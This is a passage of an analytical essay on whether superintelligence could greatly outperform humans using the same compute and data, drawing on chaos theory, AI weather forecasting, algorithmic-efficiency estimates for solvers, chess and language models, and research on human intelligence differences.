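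These calculations vary the quality of the data but not the forecaster's intelligence. Every forecaster in them knows the exact rule and applies it without mistakes. If the data stay the same, e is fixed, and a superintelligence can predict the same 49 steps as a schoolchild whose calculator keeps enough digits. So for this system, extra intelligence adds even less than Guinn claimed.

In practice, people rarely know the exact rule. A forecaster who thought the last number was 1.8999 instead of 1.9 would lose track of the object after about 20 steps, even with a perfect starting measurement. A better reasoner who worked out the correct number from past records could predict more than twice as far ahead, even with the same ångström of uncertainty about the start.

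Guinn also tested the chess program Stockfish on 100 half-finished games, this time keeping the program the same and varying the amount of computing. He compared its moves after short searches with those it preferred after searching 2^34 positions, which took about four hours. It was as likely to choose a best move after searching 2^23 positions as after 2^30, which is 128 times as many. Neither experiment compares a more intelligent reasoner with a less intelligent one, so they don't justify his conclusion that superintelligences may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. He accepted that a small advantage can matter a lot, as when a trader sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else.

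### Are people close to the limit?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make a more careful argument from chaos. They point out that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They think chaos makes some predictions this hard, however much computing power the predictor has. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can magnify it. In a system whose errors double every second, an error the size of an atom grows to a metre in about 33 seconds.

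They don't conclude that intelligence is useless for predicting chaotic systems. Nobody can predict where Guinn's object will be after a thousand steps, but it is easy to calculate how often it will be to the left of zero. A superintelligence might find similar patterns that people have missed. In some systems, though, even these averages drift unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

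Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, and so make people harder to manipulate, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole. But a manipulator doesn't need to predict every response, because it can watch what a person does and adjust. A good pinball player similarly can't predict the ball's path for long, but keeps knocking it back within reach of the flippers. Both need a constant supply of new observations, so this argument applies to an AI acting in the world, not to one confined to old records.

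Kaj Sotala, who researches the risks of advanced AI, argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the limit on what any mind can predict need not be close to what people can predict now. His evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events, such as Greece leaving the European Union. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the topics, but they also beat professional analysts who had access to classified information.

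This is some of the best evidence that better reasoning can lengthen a forecast horizon. The superforecasters could look things up, so part of their advantage may have come from collecting more information, but that doesn't easily explain why they beat analysts who could see secret files. Sotala also describes an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, in which experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasts are impossible. They may be right, but we can't conclude from the failure of human experts that no mind could do better.

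### What weather models learned from 40 years of records

Weather gives a more exact comparison because forecasters check their predictions every day. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), numerical models have been the main tool since the 1950s. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate, a few minutes at a time, how air, heat and moisture will move between them. They start from an analysis, an estimate of the whole atmosphere's current state that combines the latest measurements with an earlier forecast.

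The newer AI models learn from past weather instead. Most train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). During training, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict its state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next starting point.

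Neural networks can forecast the weather well from past records alone, which experts had long doubted was possible. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that this would take about 10^30 years of data. That estimate assumed a forecaster who looks for a past day with nearly the same weather as today and checks what happened next. The atmosphere can vary in so many ways that a close match almost never turns up. A neural network doesn't need one, because it learns a general rule for how weather changes and can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. It therefore needs roughly 10^28 times less data than the estimate, although the matching method was extremely wasteful.

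The improvement over the best physics-based forecasts is much smaller. ECMWF put its AI model, the AIFS, into full operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that, for most variables, the AIFS's errors up to 15 days ahead are 5% to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model. For rain and snow, this gives up to a day's extra warning. The AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to underestimate their strength.

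On most of ECMWF's measures, an AI model has now met Casado's test of simulating a nonlinear system for longer than conventional methods can. He could answer that a gain of a day is small and still depended on physics. ECMWF built ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics-based model, so networks trained on it benefit from decades of meteorological knowledge. Their forecasts also mostly start from analyses that the physics-based system produces.

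Each forecast also needs recent measurements. If a superintelligence had every weather record up to today but received no new ones, its day-by-day forecasts would stop being accurate within weeks. After that, it could predict only averages, such as how much rain usually falls in March.

Choosing existing data better can also improve forecasts. In 2026 ECMWF released a second version of the AIFS, with data from higher in the stratosphere and some smaller changes. ECMWF reports that forecasts at some stratospheric levels are now useful three days further ahead.

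Unusual weather is harder to forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say AI models have failed to forecast extremes with no precedent in their training data, as one would expect from Casado's argument about heavy tails. But the models can sometimes forecast an event that is new to one region if something similar has happened in another.

### Is two weeks the limit?

In GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, small errors double about once a day. By the rule from Guinn's example, a billion-fold better starting analysis would therefore add about 30 days to its forecasts. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the real atmosphere, each improvement in measurement gains less time than the one before, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. If the first improvement gained four days, the next two, the next one, and so on, the total gain would never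 reach eight days. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Most estimates based on it and on physics-based models put the limit for a single detailed forecast at about two weeks, or a little longer in the tropics.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the usual AI models don't reproduce this effect. They ran four versions of the model Pangu-Weather, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its small errors grew slowly. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Its forecasts may have failed sooner because it takes 24 times as many steps to reach the same date, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up.

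They had already seen a similar trade-off in a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small eddies. Networks given only the slow variables at widely spaced times predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than networks given all the variables at every step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the first group learned the average effect of the fast variables without picking up their rapidly growing errors. This resembles how Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells to find a simpler rule.

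An ideal reasoner could never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. The networks that saw everything must therefore have used their data poorly. This experiment is also evidence that a better reasoner could do more with the same data, at least in the artificial system.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They made GraphCast forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each with the actual weather. Then they worked backwards through the network to find how to change each forecast's initial estimate of the atmosphere to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in such estimates. The adjusted estimates reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set adjusted with higher numerical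 precision, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

Vonich and Hakim could do this only because they already knew the weather they were predicting. Guinn's object shows why hindsight helps so much. Tiny differences in where the object starts grow large over 33 steps, so someone who knows the rule and watches those steps with a ruler marked in centimetres can work out the starting point to within about an ångström, but too late to predict those steps.

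The new starting points may also have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws, which is possible because each contained about ten million adjustable numbers. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They accept that some of the improvement is specific to GraphCast, but they think such long forecasts would be hard to explain unless the atmosphere's large patterns are predictable for a month.

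That is less convincing because GraphCast doesn't show the rapid early growth of small errors that is supposed to cause the limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four more recent AI models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather patterns, in which case the weakness would hardly matter. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the weakness to the missing detail in the training data. A real-time forecast that stayed accurate well beyond two weeks would be much stronger evidence than either argument.

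Forecasters don't yet know how to find such starting points in advance. The wind and temperature corrections that Vonich and Hakim found had little relation to those needed a day or two later, so a forecaster can't simply reuse an old one. Adding the average of all 732 corrections to each starting analysis reduced the error over 30 days by only 1% to 2%.

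## How much have better methods achieved on unchanged hardware?

AlphaFold 2 used more hardware than its predecessor as well as a better method, so it can't show how much the method alone contributed. In a few fields, researchers have separated the effects of method and hardware, either by running old and new programs on the same computer or by counting the operations that successive methods need to reach the same result. The gains they measured range from none to a factor of tens of thousands.

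### Planning software

A bakery that wants to earn as much as it can from limited flour and oven time has a linear programming problem, in which earnings and resource use are proportional to the quantities chosen. In integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline sends to Madrid. Integer programming is NP-hard. Linear programming is in P, but the simplex method, which solvers have long used for it, can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems. Gwern lists the simplex method among those that "work in practice, but not in theory".

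Robert Bixby, a co-creator of the commercial solver CPLEX, ran the versions released between 1991 and 2007 on the same computer, using the same large collection of integer programming problems. He multiplied the average speedups between successive versions and found that the software had become about 29,000 times faster. Each problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so the comparison held data fixed as well as hardware.

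One of the largest gains came in the late 1990s, when a new version of the solver CPLEX ran about ten times faster than the one before. Its developers had gone through some thirty years of published mathematics and added ideas that commercial solvers had mostly ignored. This supports the view that people overlook useful methods in the records they already have. But the developers still had to test the ideas on many problems to learn which ideas helped.

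Solvers improved more slowly after about 2001. In 2022 Thorsten Koch and three colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. The newer software was about 9 times faster on linear problems and about 50 times faster on integer ones, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. They warned that these averages understate the improvement, because the new solvers finish some problems in seconds that the old ones can't solve in any reasonable time, and no speed-up can be calculated for those.

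### Chess on a 1994 computer

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2020 the researcher Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would reach Deep Blue's level on a 100-megahertz desktop computer from 1994. He estimated that better chess programs had, overall, improved play as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in computing power would, or ten years of hardware progress.

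If he is right, a desktop computer could have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue did, had anyone known how to write the program. But Stockfish's developers needed a lot of computing power to create such a program. By June 2018, volunteers had lent them more than 1,200 years of processor time to test proposed changes in over 840 million games.

Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow computers than Stockfish 8 does. So the best method for a modern machine may be a poor choice for an old one, which matters for language models too.

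A later version of Stockfish gives a more direct comparison. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network for judging positions, designed to run on an ordinary processor. They reported that the new version, Stockfish 12, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 11 as it lost. Training the network took extra computing, but both versions could play on the same machine.

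Guinn's Stockfish test in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* seems to suggest the opposite, since searching 128 times as many positions made Stockfish no more likely to choose one of the best moves. He also found that each doubling of the search beyond about half a million positions changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

But Guinn varied the computing and kept the program the same. Stockfish's developers changed the program on fixed hardware, so only their comparison shows how much a better method adds. Better judgement could still help a lot even where extra search helps little. If anything, the small returns from extra search suggest that a program that has already searched half a million positions has more to gain from judging them better.

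The test couldn't have detected better judgement, because Guinn defined the best moves as those Stockfish preferred after its longest search. A stronger program that found a better move would have counted as wrong. The returns also look larger in light of Guinn's estimate that a player who improves on an opponent's move 5% of the time, and never does worse, will win 60% to 70% of games.

Chess also shows why a gain in efficiency depends on the level of performance at which it is measured. Suppose the old program must search a trillion times as many positions as the new one to play equally well. The new program is then a trillion times more efficient at that level of play, even if it is only twice as efficient at beating a beginner.

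### Problems where methods barely improved

Solvers and chess programs are famous partly because they improved so much. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, uses a fairer sample, tracing the history of 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains the methods people have found for one problem, such as sorting a list or multiplying two tables of numbers. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first method. Another 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For moderately large problems, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved at least as much as hardware.

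Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers found 23 new families of algorithms and improved 34% of those already known. Both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson weren't sure why, but they suggested that some methods were already as good as theory allows, or that researchers had already found the easy improvements.

If a method is already optimal, even a superintelligence can't improve it, but if researchers have only run out of easy improvements, a superintelligence might find the hard ones. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, is close to optimal. Sorting a million items by comparing them two at a time takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort never needs more than about 19 million.

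Sherry and Thompson measured how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, usually in the worst case. Bixby's 29,000-fold gain would hardly show up on that measure, because his solver's worst case stayed exponential. So although they found that half the families barely improved, programs for those problems may still have become faster in practice.

### How quickly do AI models need less computing?

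Researchers can also measure how much less computing it takes to train an AI model to a given standard. An early example used AlexNet, a neural network that won a 2012 contest for recognising objects in photographs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI tested 15 newer designs and found that by 2019 the best needed 44 times fewer operations to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The networks all learned from the same collection of labelled photographs, so the gain did not come from more data.

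That figure also depends on the performance target. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, old designs can reach an easier target with a little more computing, so better methods look less important. With a harder target, better methods can look like the whole explanation for progress, because an old design might need an enormous amount of computing to reach it.

Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates close to this, but they agree less than they appear to, because one is a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another is based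 on falling prices.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure from more recent models. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a single capability score, C. Then they assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods and training data. To estimate k, they looked at families of Meta's Llama models, in which Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

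On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If computing power had stayed at GPT-4's level, better methods and data would have closed this gap in about three and a half years. Developers also used more computing power and closed it in about two and a half years.

The estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only 12 models. Estimates from different Llama families range from no yearly gain to a 50-fold yearly gain.

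The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published an even higher figure. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly the training computing needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of performance, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training computing than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold.

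The individual lines vary from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200. But even a correct figure for catching up would overstate what better methods can do on fixed hardware, because a developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training computing. That 3% excludes the computing used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

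Many newer models also use more computing for each answer. MIRI's full post compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the training computing, but was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer chains of reasoning. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, since a criminal could afford even the longer answers. It would matter to a laboratory that had to answer a million questions on one computer.

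### How much of the gain came from better data?

Epoch AI guesses that training methods are really becoming around 10 times more efficient each year, but finds the implications odd. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's training methods should be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks have fairly similar designs.

Better training data may explain part of this. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the progress credited to algorithms came from cleaner, better-chosen training text. Patel, the podcast host, and J. Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of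 recipe and text, and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

On the same text, the 2025 recipe needed 3.7 times less computing than the 2019 one, a gain of only 1.24-fold a year. Switching to the 2025 text without changing the recipe cut the computing needed 12-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

Some of the gain from text still counts when data stay the same, because it came from choosing pages better. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. The later collections come mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and their makers trained programs to pick out the most useful pages. A clever reasoner could also choose useful pages from a fixed archive, but the gain would be limited because choosing doesn't add new pages.

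Patel and Han also left out several large improvements. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so their comparison starts after the switch to that design. It also stops before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They credit reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the past two years. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what developers now use for leading models. Some of the new recipes were designed to keep much larger runs stable.

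### Do better methods need more hardware to pay off?

Ho's 2024 estimate implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind this gain by training small transformers with and without the main improvements of the period. Most improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains from every change they tested, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

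The exception was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The benefit of this switch grew with the amount of computing. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times less to reach the highest standard compared. Extending the two trends to about 10^22 operations, the estimated computing for a notable model of 2023, gives a 352-fold gain.

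Developers gained another factor of 3.7 at that scale by changing how they divided computing between making the model larger and training it on more text, and that gain also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain at about 3,360-fold and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. For someone limited to 10^16 operations, all the changes together might give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

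This makes yearly rates hard to interpret. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year, with more computing power each time but no improvement to the method. Its models would still seem to gain efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Some of the progress in the yearly estimates may therefore come from using the transformer, invented in 2017, at larger scales rather than from newer methods.

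Epoch AI notes that the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 operations, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the trend about 100,000-fold to reach the scale of 2023 models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also found little sign that the benefit of new methods grows with scale. But its data came from published models, which tend to be larger in later years, so the effects of time and scale are hard to separate. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the benefit does grow with scale, but the size of this effect at 10^22 operations remains a guess.

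If the effect is as large as Gundlach and colleagues think, past rates overstate what would have happened on unchanged hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if enough computing power is available for training. Automated researchers could then invent much better algorithms and see little benefit until someone built more data centres. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* adds that researchers would never have found most of the methods if computing hadn't become cheaper.

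However, a superintelligence using today's hardware would not be limited to 10^16 operations, because it could use the largest computers ever built and look for methods that work best at that size. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in the computing power used to train them, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Some progress therefore seems possible without larger computers, though perhaps less than the headline rates suggest.

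### Can an AI speed up training code?

Anthropic tests whether its models can find such gains themselves. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. *The Research Loop*, a commentary on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

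The correctness checks keep the result the same, and a speed-up is meaningful only if the old and new code run on the same machine, so in that respect this is a gain on unchanged hardware. But Anthropic didn't keep the computing power behind the two Claude models constant, so the improvement from 3 to 52 doesn't show that intelligence rose while computing power stayed the same.

A program can also run 52 times faster without doing 52 times fewer operations. Slow code often leaves most of a processor idle while it waits for data, and a good programmer can rearrange the work to keep more of it busy. On a fixed machine this is just as useful as cutting operations, but the gains end once the whole processor is busy. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, its chips ran at roughly 40% of their theoretical maximum. Even perfect code could have made the same calculation only about 2.5 times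 faster, and any further speedup would have required a different calculation.

### How long would a billion-fold gain take?

If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, a billionfold improvement takes 9/log₁₀(g) years. The table shows this time for the estimates above.

| What improved | Yearly gain | Years to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipes, with the same text | 1.24 | 96 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 39 |
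| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 19 |
| Leading language models, Ho and colleagues | 6 | 12 |
| Catching up, MIRI, median | 16 | 7.5 |
| Catching up, MIRI, weighted | 60 | 5 |

Nobody has seen any of these trends continue anywhere near a billion-fold, though the bottom rows make a gain that large look close. One of Scher's lines starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The computing needed to match GPT-4's level fell about 8.6-fold a year over the next 28 months, or about 150-fold in total. Another 150-fold fall would bring the total to only about 22,000-fold.

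The calculation also assumes that each year's improvement leaves room for another just as large. Disputes over headroom, the gap between the best known method and the best possible one, are about this assumption. Past gains prove only that there was room before they were made, so somebody like Casado can accept all of them and still expect the next factor of a thousand to be impossible.

Llama 3.1 illustrates what a billion-fold gain in efficiency would require. Meta trained the largest version on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or roughly 2.4 trillion per token. A method a billion times more efficient would have to produce an equally good model with about 2,400 operations per token, or skip most of the text and use more operations on the rest. The model has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so 2,400 operations wouldn't be enough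 to use even a millionth of them once. The new method would therefore have to learn very differently from any of today's language models, and we can't infer from a steady trend in the efficiency of existing methods whether such a method exists.

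## What do differences between brains show?

Human brains learn very differently from today's language models. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by age 20. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 70,000 times as much text. People also differ a great deal from one another, and some who expect superintelligence take this as evidence that intelligence can rise without more compute or data.

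They point out that people's brains have the same parts and similar numbers of neurons, and that people spend about as many years learning about the same world. Yet Einstein worked out general relativity, and most people couldn't have done so in a thousand years. If he had no more compute or data than anyone else, the difference must come from small changes in how his brain was organised. Evolution made those changes blindly, so an engineer who understood them might go much further.

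### Do people have the same hardware?

Researchers can measure the volume of a living brain with a scanner and compare it with IQ, though nobody can count the brain's operations. IQ only ranks people, but that is enough to calculate a correlation. A correlation of 0 would mean that volume doesn't help predict someone's score, and a correlation of 1 would mean that it predicts the score exactly.

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Their estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which studies they included and how they combined them. The first study to use brain scans reported 0.51, but later ones mostly found much less.

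With a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ scores. These scores have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points, which would still be about 14.6 points among people whose brains all had the same volume. Men have larger brains than women on average, but Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report little or no difference in average intelligence. They think other features of brain structure and connections probably make up for the difference in size.

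So brain size explains very little of the variation in IQ, as the argument requires. But two brains of the same size may perform different numbers of operations. People with higher IQ scores tend to react faster, and some of their brains may perform more operations per second, which would give them more compute rather than a better method.

The evidence that organisation matters more than size is still weak. Deary and colleagues describe two results that they say need replicating. In a study of 296 young adults, patterns of similarity between brain regions predicted up to 40% of the differences in intelligence. In another, of 884 people, patterns of brain activity at rest predicted 20%. In a much larger sample of middle-aged people, several measures of brain structure together accounted for only 5.4% of the differences, no more than total brain volume did alone.

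### What do high scorers achieve?

Test scores predict achievement even among very able people. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, researchers gave 13-year-olds the SAT, an American test for university applicants, because ordinary school tests are too easy to separate the best students. They followed more than 2,300 children from the top 1% for over 25 years. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report in *Intellectual Precocity* that the top quarter of this group earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter, and they conclude that more ability matters at every level.

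The study also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44% earned a doctorate, compared with less than 2% of the general population, and 15% earned a patent, compared with about 1%.

That makes them about 15 times as likely to hold a patent, but not 15 times as intelligent. Suppose only people above a certain level of ability get patents, and one person in 1,000 is above that level. In a group whose average ability is one standard deviation higher, about 18 in 1,000 would be above it. A modest difference in ability can therefore cause a large difference in how often people achieve something rare.

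Credit for discoveries exaggerates differences further, because it goes to whoever finishes first. The mathematician David Hilbert was working on the equations of general relativity when Einstein completed them in November 1915. If Einstein had been a little slower, Hilbert might have received much more of the credit, even though Einstein had spent years developing the theory.

Scores also leave most of the variation in achievement unexplained. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) cites an average correlation of 0.19 between ability and creative achievement in science. The true figure may be higher, because most of the studies relied on self-reported achievements and the average left out gifted students. But even a correlation twice as high would account for only about 14% of the variation.

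### Training, position and luck

People also differ in their training. Wai and Brown describe a study in which talented students who had more opportunities to learn science before university later earned more doctorates and patents, even after the researchers partly adjusted for mathematical ability. The keenest students may have sought out more opportunities, so the teaching may not explain all of the difference. The effect of where someone studies is just as hard to separate from ability. The École Normale Supérieure in Paris and the California Institute of Technology have produced the most science prizewinners for their size, but both choose their students very carefully.

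*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 top performers, including Nobel laureates and chess players. In chess, the world's top ten players under 14 and the later top ten adults were nearly 90% different people. Across the fields studied, the very best adults had usually practised more disciplines when young, and improved more slowly at first, than adults just below them. This suggests that the kind of training matters as well as the amount. However, comparing only people who reached the top can be misleading. If some got there through early talent and others through broad training, those with more of one will tend to have less of the other, even if both help.

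The best-known case against IQ has a similar problem. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected 1,528 children, most of them for their high IQs. He rejected William Shockley and Luis Alvarez based on their test scores, and both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. None of the children he chose ever won a Nobel. According to the magazine Nautilus, the successful men in his group had about the same IQs as the unsuccessful ones.

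But Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates and found that he was unlikely to pick a future laureate even if IQ helps people win. Nobel Prizes are extremely rare, and he set a very high IQ cut-off. Gwern, in *Genius Revisited Revisited*, similarly explains why a New York elementary school for high-IQ children produced no Nobel laureates. If one person in a million wins a Nobel and these children are 100 times as likely to win one, a school with 600 of them should expect 0.06 winners. IQ tests of very young children are also unreliable. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 with adult IQ, those who score 150 will average only about 125 as adults.

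Luck affects who makes a discovery, too. Alexander Fleming found penicillin in 1928 because mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria while he was on holiday. But luck doesn't explain repeated success well. In 1905 alone, Einstein published special relativity, an explanation of how light knocks electrons out of metal, and an analysis of jiggling particles that helped prove that atoms exist.

Chess gives a clearer idea of how much more one brain can do than another. In a simultaneous exhibition, a grandmaster plays perhaps 20 amateurs at once and usually beats nearly all of them. Each amateur can think about one game the whole time, while the grandmaster has a twentieth of that time for each. The grandmaster is therefore at least 20 times more efficient at this task, on much the same hardware. But the grandmaster has spent thousands more hours studying chess, so the players haven't had equal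 data, and the difference may be due more to practice than to the brain.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is far larger than any gap between people, but the hardware differs too. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's, and humans take longer to grow up. In AI terms, humans have a larger network and a longer training run. If that training lasted twice as long, a human would use about six times as much compute to learn as a chimpanzee.

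The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. She found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. If the human brain is mostly an enlarged primate brain, our advantage over chimpanzees is better evidence for the value of more computing power than for that of a better method.

Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. A chimpanzee's brain has about 30% of the volume of a human's. Human brain volumes have a standard deviation of about 10%, so a chimpanzee's brain is about seven standard deviations below the human average. If brain volume and IQ have a correlation of 0.24, each standard deviation lowers the expected IQ by 3.6 points, so a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain should have an IQ of about 75. People with that score hold conversations and handle money, and no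 chimpanzee can do either as well. The calculation proves little, because it assumes the same linear relationship holds far outside the range measured in people. But it suggests that extra neurons matter much more between species than between people, or that something else changed too.

The two species diverged only six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution. People who expect rapid progress in AI infer that the changes separating the species were fairly simple. They may be right, but a simple change could still have added neurons.

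### Is culture the missing data?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that humans succeed mainly because each generation inherits what earlier ones learned. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon grate it, wash it and let it stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste, and the remaining poison might take years to cause obvious harm, so one person would find it very hard to work out why the other steps are necessary. The recipe is a form of data, because it preserves the results of many people's trials.

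*Limits to Learning*, an online essay based on Henrich's ideas, gives the reverse example of Arctic explorers who had the same kind of brain as the Inuit but starved because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted and built shelters. Human brains have also changed little in the past 10,000 years, while people have gone from stone tools to landing on the moon.

Henrich also cites an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a similar number of two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others. However, two-year-olds have years of development ahead, so the experiment doesn't show that human adults reason no better than chimpanzees.

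*Limits to Learning* says the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". If so, a chimpanzee raised by humans should learn much of what a child does. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of coaching she could say about four words. Chimpanzees' mouths and throats are poorly suited to speech, but even the chimpanzees that learned signs instead learned a few hundred at most, while a six-year-old child knows thousands of words.

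Other species have accumulated little culture, which supports the same conclusion. Some chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, and capuchin monkeys crack nuts with stones. Young animals copy these skills, but adults rarely teach them, and few skills seem to build on earlier ones. According to the essay, some species had to be first, and humans "were simply first". That could explain why no second species has caught up, but not why so many others have made so little progress.

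The essay gives a better answer elsewhere, that evolution prepared human brains to imitate. But an inborn ability to learn more from the same teacher is part of what people mean by intelligence. Culture may supply most of the data, while a better method of learning, perhaps along with more neurons, lets humans use it.

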